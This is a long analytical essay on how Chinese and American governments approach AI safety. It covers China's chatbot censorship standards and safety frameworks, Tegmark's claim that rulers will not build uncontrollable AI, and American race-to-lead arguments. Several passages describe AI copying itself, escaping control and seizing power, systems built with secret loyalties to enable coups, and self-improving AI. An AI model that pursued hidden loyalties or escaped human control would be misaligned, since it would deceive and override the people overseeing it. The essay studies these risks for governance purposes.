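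The Measures don't specify how to carry out the assessment. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, set out the procedure in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published its successor, the national standard *Cybersecurity Technology*, which took effect on 1 November. Both documents list the same 31 risks in the same order.

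| Group of risks, in order | Number of risks | Minimum test questions for each |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

The first group starts with subversion of state power, then harm to national security or the national image, then separatism and threats to social stability. Terrorism is fourth, followed by ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else that Chinese law prohibits.

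To test a chatbot, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, which has to cover only the first two groups of risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. A third bank, also of at least 500 questions, contains questions the model should answer, including some about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by training its chatbot to avoid discussing China instead of giving acceptable answers.

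These thresholds suit offensive speech much better than catastrophic risks. A government can tolerate a chatbot that gives an objectionable answer to one provocative question in ten, but not one that gives working instructions for a biological weapon at the same rate. The pass rates are also averages, and a bank of 2,000 questions may contain as few as 50 on any one political risk. In theory, a model could fail all 50 and still score above 90%.

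In its 2024 document, TC260 also told companies to watch for long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits this passage. Companies never had to test for these risks, because the passage was in chapter four and the assessment covered only chapters five to eight. The 2025 standard does require companies to inspect their models for hidden backdoors and to prepare emergency measures, and its ban on promoting terrorism might cover some questions about weapons.

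The 2025 standard is formally a recommendation, but companies can hardly ignore it because it is meant to support the filing that the Measures require. According to China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, no company can legally launch a model in China without filing it with the CAC and passing the CAC's standards. CSET, in its introduction to the English translation, is less sure that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements on companies competing so fiercely.

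### The AI Safety Governance Framework

In September 2024, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* as guidance for developers, service providers and users. It covers many more dangers than the chatbot rules do. These include false or harmful content that may threaten citizens' lives, national security and "ideological security", as well as "cognitive warfare", foreign export restrictions, and AI helping non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

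The last risk on TC260's list is that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. TC260 classed this as an ethical risk and listed it after discrimination and changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education. The only remedies it recommended for the whole category were filtering data and outputs for discrimination and giving AI systems in key sectors emergency controls.

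Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes a passage on sudden "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI systems might replicate themselves and compete with humanity for control. Most of this was already in version 1.0, as was the advice to keep data about weapons of mass destruction out of training. The bigger change is in what TC260 asks developers to do about loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that a new appendix puts human control at the top of its principles for trustworthy AI. Humans should keep the final say at critical stages, though this could equally mean an engineer, a minister or a Party secretary. Developers should also install "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

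The second version also covers open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. TC260 warns that a flaw in such a model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. The only remedy it proposes is to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. A circuit breaker is of little use once thousands of people have their own copies of a model. But China has much to lose from a serious restriction, because its companies publish many of the best open models with the government's general support.

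Chinese experts have explained in official outlets what they think the new version protects. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, named national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that AI must not develop runaway risks that threaten human survival. Semi-official explanations of Chinese policy therefore now include human survival, alongside national security and a "social stability" that the chatbot rules protect from dissent. Neither expert says which of these goals would take priority if they conflicted.

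The Framework has no legal force. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the AI risk guidance of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect Chinese officials to turn the Framework into binding requirements much faster. Some evidence supports this. Four months after version 1.0 was released, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect within another nine months. Ten days after version 2.0 was released, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI systems by their intelligence, use and scale.

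However, the labelling rule is again about content. It helps people recognize fakes and helps censors trace them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that had become more cautious after its rules on generative AI and was in no hurry to issue further binding law.

An amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, commits the state to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision for AI, but gives developers no specific duty to prevent loss of control. It also places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and Xi's security concept. That same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, described defences for AI as still exploratory in its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). Regulators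 may therefore be slow to require tests for loss of control simply because good tests do not yet exist.

### What the security ministry fears

Chen's Ministry of State Security is responsible for counter-espionage, foreign intelligence and political security, so its statements are a good place to look for the Party's own fears. On 16 November 2023, two weeks after China signed the Bletchley Declaration, it published an article on AI. According to Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023), the ministry warned of data theft, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. It added that by replacing human labour, AI could affect economic security, social security "and even political security". The threat to the Party here seems to come from workers who lose their jobs.

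On 15 April 2025, Chen published an essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. AI was the only technology Chen named in a passage on technological change, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Chen wrote that AI could reshape civilization, global power and the way societies are governed, and accused advanced countries of trying to stop latecomers from catching up. Chen also called for stronger risk assessment to keep new technologies "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

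The newsletter takes that phrase as a sign that Chen worries about loss of control. The phrase is weak evidence of this because Party leaders had used almost the same words for years, and Sheehan judges from the context that the leaders meant national security and China's sovereign control over AI.

The ministry's next warning, on 5 August 2025, concerned false and biased training data. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that the ministry cited research in which training data containing 0.01% false text raised harmful outputs by 11.2%. The ministry feared market manipulation, public panic and wrong medical diagnoses. Chen wrote about AI again in *Qiushi* on 15 April 2026, this time describing military AI as a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

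In these accounts, the ministry worries mostly about spies, hackers, foreign armies and bad information, and human extinction does not come up. But an intelligence service's job is to look for human enemies, so its warnings may reflect that job more than the leadership's views. Ten days after Chen's 2025 essay, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China counts this among the most specific discussions of AI safety in any high-level Chinese document, though Xi did not say what the risks were.

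### Information control or fear of catastrophe

Analysts disagree about what these documents show. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, which Singer took as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers. China Media Project replied that ten of the seventeen had helped write the chatbot standard, and that this standard is a better guide to what Chinese companies mean by "safety". It examined sample test questions that one of the main bodies behind the standard had helped write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as an attack on national unity.

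The group then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and praised the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's model named some, but also promoted government initiatives. The group asked only a few questions of three models, but the answers suggest that the political requirements affect the products.

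Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about extreme risks alongside the political controls. The best evidence for their view may be a document from a July 2024 meeting of the Party's top leadership, which called for systems to oversee AI safety. Sheehan notes that the call appears in a passage on public safety, close to food, drugs and biosecurity, while AI-generated content is covered in a separate section. Senior Party officials evidently distinguish AI's threats to public safety from the political problems its content may cause.

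The two sides disagree less than it seems. Sheehan and Singer also write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect this to change. China Media Project supports dialogue about catastrophic risks. They disagree about how seriously to take the guidance, so it helps to distinguish the guidance from companies' existing duties.

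| Danger | Duties under the chatbot rules | Guidance in the Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive content | Filter it, test for it, report it, and file public services with the regulator | Further advice on information and ideology |
| Weapons of mass destruction | None specific, beyond the ban on promoting terrorism | Keep sensitive data out of training |
| Open models | The same as for other models offered to the public | Assess how flaws spread |
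| Loss of control | None specific | Keep humans in charge and install circuit breakers |

China Media Project is right about current law. A company risks losing permission to operate if its chatbot criticizes the Party, but none of these rules stop it from building a model that can copy itself. Companies' safety work seems to reflect this. In April 2025, Alibaba and a state standards institute published a detailed account of Alibaba's safety work. AI Safety in China found that the account dealt mostly with compliance with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

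Still, the lack of a binding rule on loss of control doesn't prove that officials are indifferent to it. When the Measures came out in 2023, few governments had such rules, whereas Chinese censors already had decades of practice, lists of forbidden subjects and companies used to obeying them. Regulators may have started with censorship as much because they knew how to do it as because they valued it more. Sheehan and Singer's evidence is mainly about what China will do next, and a mandatory standard on loss of control would support it.

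### One official with two fears

Perhaps some officials care about Party rule and others about humanity. The China AI Safety and Development Association gives some support to this. Chinese experts launched it in February 2025 as their counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association to a small group of well-connected people who had warned of catastrophe for years, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

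The association mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't appear to test models, and it imposes no safety requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues think the government supports it largely because it wants a place in international discussions. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. If the people most worried about human survival work in such bodies while the internet regulator writes the binding rules, foreign negotiators may be too optimistic about Chinese policy.

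But the two groups overlap a lot. TC260 wrote both the Framework and the original chatbot requirements. Some of the association's member institutions test whether models give answers that harm China's image and whether they help with dangerous chemicals. A Wang Yingchun is listed among the main drafters of the 2025 chatbot standard, presumably the same researcher who wrote that the Framework protects the long-term survival of humanity. Someone can believe both that chatbots should not undermine the Party and that AI should not kill everyone, and for most purposes the two beliefs don't conflict. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control.

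Some Chinese scholars avoid choosing between regime survival and human survival by treating human survival as part of national security. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a Party-run journal in February 2025 that existential risk from AI belongs on the national security agenda. This approach gives officials a respectable reason to work on the risk and makes agreement with other countries easier. It also means that decisions about how to respond are made within a security system that puts the Party first.

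Protecting political security is more likely to conflict with preventing a catastrophe when prevention requires people to speak out. In March 2025, scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed that an AI law should protect whistleblowers who report major dangers or falsified safety assessments. Whistleblowers would make loss of control less likely but might embarrass officials. The proposal is an expert draft, not a government bill.

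In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a paper on setting minimum safety limits for AI, Weng (2025) uses the image of a "Chernobyl accident" and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Weng is a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The Soviet Communist Party and the people living near the Chernobyl reactor had the same interest in keeping it safe, but their interests diverged once it exploded in April 1986. The residents needed to know at once, but Soviet officials waited until the following afternoon to evacuate Pripyat, the nearest town. They told the rest of the country only on the evening of 28 April, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout.

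## The claim that no ruling party would build an AI it cannot control

Even a ruling party that doesn't care about its citizens' lives has reason to fear a runaway AI, because the AI might take its place. Some people who want limits on AI find this reassuring, because it means nobody has to persuade autocrats to care about humanity. They are usually talking about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that at least matches people at most mental work. The best-known advocates of the argument are Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

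### What Musk told Chinese officials

Musk met senior officials in China at the end of May 2023. He discussed the trip with two members of Congress in a live audio conversation on 12 July. Chowdhury reports in *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders* that Musk said he had warned them a "digital superintelligence" could usurp the Communist Party and take charge of the country. "I think that did resonate," Musk said. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence." He also thought the Chinese government was regulating AI partly because of this risk, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*.

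Musk is the only source for all of this. He admitted in the same discussion that he had "some vested interest in China", and he had launched xAI that day. In September he told American senators behind closed doors that he had raised superintelligence with senior Chinese officials, according to an unnamed participant cited in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023). That shows he told the story consistently, but it doesn't independently confirm it.

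Tegmark later retold the story with a stronger ending. In a CNBC interview from late 2024, reposted as Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, he recalled Musk describing a "very strong reaction" from officials, some of whom "really hadn't thought about that". Tegmark said China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. CNBC asked Tesla and the Chinese foreign ministry about the story, and the ministry did not immediately respond.

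China's rules on generative AI came out on 13 July, about six weeks after Musk's trip, but the internet regulator had published a draft on 11 April, seven weeks before the trip. China had also regulated AI before then, with rules on recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022. And the generative AI rules don't cover loss of control. Musk may well have startled some officials, but the rules aren't evidence that he did.

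Tegmark's argument doesn't depend on the anecdote. He told CNBC that "even if the U.S. didn't exist", the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AGI "because they want to be in control". He expected the American and Chinese governments each to impose safety standards on their own companies, purely to protect themselves. He thought they would then worry about North Korea or someone else building AGI, and push the rest of the world to join a moratorium. He told a Lisbon conference the same autumn that whoever gets AGI first will "lose control to this future machine species", according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*.

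In spring 2026 Tegmark repeated the argument at a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he says that "our government doesn't want to be overthrown" and that he suspects the Chinese one doesn't either. He was more careful in one respect than in 2024, when he had talked as if the Chinese government already had all the motive it needed. He now said the incentives would align once national security officials in both countries understood that the winner of the race would lose control.

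### The same motive can favour building

The argument has three steps:

1. Rulers want to stay in control.
2. A superintelligence may escape anyone's control.
3. So rulers will not build one.

Almost nobody disputes the first step, that rulers want to stay in control. But that also gives them a reason to want AI, which is a very good tool for keeping control. Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House committee on China, made this objection to Musk during the 2023 discussion. Gallagher said that even if Chinese leaders took the warning seriously, it would not slow them down enough, and that Xi Jinping would use AI to cement "totalitarian control".

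Chinese plans since then give Gallagher some support. According to Cowhig (2026), a 2025 government blueprint for spreading AI through the economy also covers policing, public safety and the management of cyberspace. Cowhig translated a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who calls AI a strategic industry and wants China to seize the initiative in it. Chen describes innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". He would presumably have reversed those priorities if he thought AI was likely to overthrow the Party.

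None of this refutes Tegmark, who distinguishes between AI in general and AI too capable to control. A government can want a great deal of AI without wanting any it cannot control. But it has to know when AI becomes too capable to control, and a government that gains power with each improvement has a reason to set that threshold higher than a cautious engineer would. The earlier calculation about a ruler facing a coup applies here too, since a ruler who is likely to lose power anyway may accept some risk of losing it to a machine.

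### Do Chinese leaders expect AI to escape?

Rulers will hold back only if they believe the second step. They might instead think that superintelligence is impossible or very distant, or that they could control it.

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that she "would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities" out of fear for Party rule. She said that people had made similar predictions about the internet and that all of them were wrong. She expected the Chinese government to try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology may do inside the country.

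Party leaders' experience with the internet helps explain what they believe about controlling AI, but it is weak evidence that they're right. They heard for years that the internet would bring them down, built a huge system of censorship, and are still in power. That would make anyone sceptical of the next such warning. But the internet had no goals of its own, and the censors had to outwit only people, who were no cleverer than they were. They could also make mistakes and try again. A superintelligence that had escaped would be cleverer than the people trying to control it, and they wouldn't get a second try.

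By 2026 some official writers were taking the second step seriously. In January the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran a dialogue on superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. A few months later, Zeng told the Sanders panel that there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep a superintelligence safe enough. In September regulators released a third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of control as a core risk. In mid-November an article in the Party journal *Qiushi* described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

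However, the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. Later that month, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website called for red lines and for AI to remain under human control at all times, while leaving industry reasonable room to experiment. In July, Xi urged an audience in Shanghai to keep AI under human control and, according to ThePrint, made clear that China intends to lead the AI revolution. These are the words of people who think control is difficult but achievable, whereas Tegmark's argument depends on them thinking it is impossible, or at least very unlikely.

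Others in the government seem less worried. In September, Chinese officials dismissed American warnings of catastrophe as "fearmongering". Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen's essay from the same week does not mention human extinction. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks". Thorbecke quotes this in a later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), and finds it unhelpful. Xu may be sincere, but developers who don't believe in a danger until they reach it will not stop before they get there.

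One observer, jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they expect a very capable worker that someone still manages. That would explain how people can openly discuss the dangers of AI and still see no conflict between building it and keeping control. This is only his impression, though, and he says it could change quickly.

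### A rival's superintelligence

Tegmark adds "even if the U.S. didn't exist" to strengthen his argument, but the argument works best in a world without the U.S. Rulers with no rival can stay safe from superintelligence by not building it, but rulers with a rival may still lose power to the rival's superintelligence, whether it escapes control or does exactly what its owners want.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that any superintelligence has a 30% chance of escaping and removing every government, whoever builds it. Suppose also that a rival is certain to build one and, if that system obeys, has a 50% chance of using it to topple the rulers. If the rulers don't build their own, they have a 65% chance of losing power (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50). If they do, and their system protects them from the rival as long as it obeys, they lose power only if at least one of the two systems escapes. Treating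 the two escapes as independent, the chance of that is 51% (1 − 0.70 × 0.70). So they build, and the chance that some AI escapes rises from 30% to 51%.

In this simple model, rulers build superintelligence whenever they think the rival's obedient AI is more likely to topple them than their own AI is to escape their control. This holds even if they accept that superintelligence might unseat them and might kill everyone.

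Chinese officials do worry about American AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that threatens Chinese infrastructure. Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Americans worry about Chinese AI too. The Future of Life Institute, which argues against a race, concedes that some readers will think the existential risk is small enough to accept if the alternative is permanent Chinese dominance.

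This weakens the claim that each government will hold back on its own, but not the case for a pact. If the rival also abstains, and each side can verify this, the risk that the rulers in the example lose power to AI falls from 51% to almost zero. Rulers who fear a rival would want an international moratorium before they restrain themselves, so Tegmark seems to have the order wrong when he expects national restraint to come first.

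### Nobody decides to build an uncontrollable AI

Companies, not ruling parties, build AI systems, one improvement at a time. The claim that no ruling party would build an AI it cannot control therefore assumes that the party would notice the danger in time and step in.

A good example is Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which raised 33.5 billion yuan in September 2026 and earmarked about 60% of it for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. Zhipu plans for each generation of its GLM models to train in an environment that the previous one built, according to *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), a report from the news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The models would produce much of their own training data, create and check their own tasks, and improve the software they run on.

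Zhipu has begun automating AI development, starting with software. An AI agent running on its GLM-5.3 model did most of the work of adapting a smaller model to Chinese-made chips and raised the system's throughput 3.2 times in two weeks, according to a Yicai report of 17 September. Tang Jie, the company's founder, said that full recursive self-improvement was still far off but that the smallest version of the loop already existed. People still set the goals, build the feedback the agents learn from, and review every high-risk change. But Zhipu decides which changes count as high-risk, and competition gives it a reason to classify few of them that way.

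Tang has called self-improvement a critical path to AGI while warning that it creates new risks for human oversight, Li reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026). Other Chinese developers are also working on self-improving AI. In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan titled "The Last AI Built by Humans", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

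The Party could stop any of these companies at any time. It has cracked down on larger ones, and its officials can act faster than most elected governments because they don't need a court's permission. But each step in using AI to improve AI makes the product cheaper or better, and no single step is the decision to build something uncontrollable. China's filing duties cover only public services, so a company can continue this process for a long time before they apply. The Party has not intervened so far, which is weak evidence against Tegmark because current systems may be well short of the point where he expects it to. Still, if fear of losing control were already a strong motive, there would probably be some limit on self-improving AI by now, or at least a duty to report it.

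### Coups with AI

Rulers have always had more to fear from other people than from machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or one person, seize power, even in an established democracy.

Their starting point is that coups have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and some of them may refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would no longer need these people's consent.

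The paper describes three ways a leader or small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state or military leader could replace people with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems that seem to serve the government or army actually obey someone else. Or a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use its advice on strategy, persuasion, weapons and hacking to gather power until nobody could resist them. The paper proposes rules against such uses, audits for hidden loyalties, access for several institutions instead of one, and more than one supplier for critical government systems.

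The argument is a forecast, since nobody has carried out such a coup. It depends on AI systems being more capable than people and on armed forces being willing to rely on them. Plotters might also face opponents with equally capable AI systems. But such a coup requires much weaker assumptions than the extinction scenario does, because the AI only has to follow instructions.

Ruling parties have faced this problem before in other forms. Chen's list of six AI risks begins with threats to political security from "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" who use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. Chen was writing about propaganda, not coups, but in both cases people who oppose the Party have a tool that works as intended. Musk is an odd messenger from this point of view, since a Party official might reasonably have worried more about a foreign billionaire who was about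 to start a company to build a superintelligence than about the superintelligence itself.

### A fear that governments have in common but do not share

Every government has a reason to prevent an AI-enabled coup against itself, and rulers need no persuading that coups are real. But the risk of coups gives rival governments less reason to reach an agreement than the risk of extinction does, because a coup in one country may not harm the others. An AI built in a Chinese laboratory that killed everyone would kill Americans too, whereas American officials might be alarmed, indifferent or pleased if a Chinese general used AI to overthrow the Politburo. They might fear a reckless new ruler with nuclear weapons and also hope for a friendlier one. So a government can take most of its precautions against coups at home, without asking a rival for anything.

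Incumbents could also carry out a coup themselves. Davidson and colleagues include heads of government among the likely plotters, and an elected president who used loyal AI to stay in office after losing an election would be carrying out a coup. Such leaders would gladly audit AI systems for loyalty to generals and company founders, but would be less keen to give courts and opposition parties access to the same systems, or to let outsiders check for loyalty to the leader. In a one-party state, the leader and the rest of the ruling group have a similar conflict of interest. If AI replaces officers and officials, the leader no longer depends on supporters who could remove him, so his colleagues have more to lose from it than he does.

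The interests of governments overlap most on methods for finding an AI's hidden goals. An inspector looking for a secret loyalty to a general does much the same work as one looking for goals the AI has developed by itself, because both want to know what the system would do if it were no longer concealing its goals. Governments could therefore share these methods even if one cared only about plots and the other only about extinction. They would have to accept that a dictator could use the same methods to detect AI that is disloyal to him.

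### Whose control?

An AI that reliably obeyed its owner would remove the danger Musk and Tegmark describe, because it would not pursue goals that nobody had given it. Humanity would still face other dangers, since an owner might order the AI to build a terrible weapon, and two obedient systems could fight a war for their owners. Obedience would do much less to protect a regime, whose safety would still depend on who owned the AI.

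| Whom the AI obeys | Danger to humanity from loss of control | Effect on a ruling party | Effect on its leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High | May remove it | May remove him |
| A foreign government | Low | May remove it | May remove him |
| A company founder or general | Low | May remove it | May remove him |
| The leader alone | Low | Leaves other members dependent on him | Strengthens him |
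| The party leadership as a group | Low | Strengthens it | Depends on his colleagues |

Technical work on making AI obedient moves the world out of the first row but doesn't affect which other row it ends up in. The regime's obvious response is to own the most capable systems or control the companies that do. That protects it from founders and generals, but it also frightens foreign governments and raises the stakes of every struggle within the leadership. It could also make a dictatorship much harder to end.

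Official Chinese statements leave room for this reading. When Xi told Donald Trump that AI must remain under human control, he didn't say which humans. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July speech compares the speech with an essay published the day before in the Party's top theory journal. The contributor writes that the essay, taken at face value, suggests Party leaders are moving towards a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power, while Western debates emphasize existential risk. This idea isn't necessarily sinister, since many supporters of democracy also worry about people handing their judgment to machines. But a party that already claims to exercise power on the people's behalf could easily take "human control" to mean control by the Party.

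China's policy on open models may eventually show which concern matters more. Once a company has published a model, anyone can download it and use it as they like, including dissidents and foreign spies. In July Xi was still encouraging open-source development, but the same contributor notes media reports that the government may restrict foreign access to some Chinese models. The contributor can't tell whether the motive is fear of misaligned AI or a wish to keep hold of the technology. Limits that applied only to foreigners would do little to prevent loss of control, since an AI could escape just as easily from a data centre in Hangzhou.

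AI could also be built to refuse to help anyone, including its owner, seize power illegally. An elected government that accepted this would give up nothing it is entitled to, though some leaders would resent it. In China the Party decides what is illegal, so the same refusal would protect whoever currently leads the Party.

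## American AI policy: national lead, human survival and incumbents' interests

American officials usually describe AI policy as serving the nation, and they have no phrase like "political security" for keeping the governing party in office. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory.

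The plan does cover some catastrophic risks. It tells officials to test whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it supports research on understanding and controlling AI. But it treats these risks mostly as national security problems and does not discuss human extinction. At a Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance had already warned that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

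### Trump's guardrails

President Trump went further on 14 September 2026, when he called himself the "Hoax Buster" on his social network and said the latest hoax was that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president", according to Chitwood's *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (2026).

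Eight days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also claimed a large lead over China and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", using his new name for AI (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also argues for keeping the lead.

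Trump's main argument against the warnings about AI was that the same people had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, traces this to a 2018 UN report about the danger of warming passing 1.5 degrees Celsius, which did not predict that everyone would die. Even a wrong climate forecast would be weak evidence about AI.

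Like Mao in 1957, Trump puts the chance of human extinction at about zero, and anyone who believes that has nothing to lose by racing. His statements therefore don't show that he is indifferent to human survival. They are better evidence of whom he trusts. His claim that the only guardrail is a strong and smart president was probably a boast, but it implies that AI is safe only while such a president is in office, and that voters take a risk by replacing him.

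Trump's other guardrail is the Department of Justice, which he told the UN would watch AI closely. Prosecutors can deter some misuse by punishing people who commit crimes with AI. They can do much less about loss of control, because they usually act after harm has occurred, and Congress has passed no general law that requires developers to show they can control their models. In December 2025 Trump had also ordered the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

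Trump may have spoken differently in private. Two days after the UN speech, he held talks with Xi Jinping in Washington and, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, said that AI "concerns the future of humanity". Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control': Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump*, notes that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning. Hours before the talks, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

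Some American legislators, on both the left and the right, openly cite human survival as a concern. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, brought American and Chinese scientists together to discuss what his office's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation* calls an existential threat. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. But legislators can call for restraint without being held responsible if the United States loses its lead, so their words are weaker evidence of what they would do in the White House.

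### A lead as the safety plan

The best-known argument that the race serves human survival comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series, he argued that the United States and its allies had to build superintelligence before China did. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall. He also thought a long lead would make AI safer, because a country one or two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety, while one only a month or two ahead could not. He argued that the leading country could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

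On this view, the lead protects both the nation and humanity. These aims conflict when the leading country must decide whether to give up some of its lead by pausing development. Suppose, for illustration, that a six-month pause would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 20% to 12% but raise the chance that a rival wins from 5% to 15%. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction would keep going, because pausing raises the total chance of disaster from 25% to 27%. It would pause only if it considered defeat less than 80% as bad as extinction, so the safety plan depends on the leading government not fearing defeat too much.

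Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present government would make that choice, since it has announced that it is pursuing global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. They also point out that Aschenbrenner seems to expect that China will neither attack before the Americans succeed nor resist effectively afterwards. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home, the outcome Aschenbrenner feared from Beijing.

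Gideon Futerman, an AI governance researcher, criticized the argument on different grounds in 2024, drawing on Sears's finding that governments tend to fail to address threats to humanity when they treat them as contests between nations. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Only one of seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to the danger that AI itself poses to everyone.

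Futerman's main objection, which doesn't depend on word counts (they prove little), is that a government seeking the lead will find it hard to slow down later. It must first persuade its officials and the public that national survival depends on staying ahead, so it can't easily tell them a few years later that slowing down is safe. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Futerman also thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause with almost no argument. If superintelligence needs a vast national effort, as Aschenbrenner predicted, governments could delay it by not making that effort.

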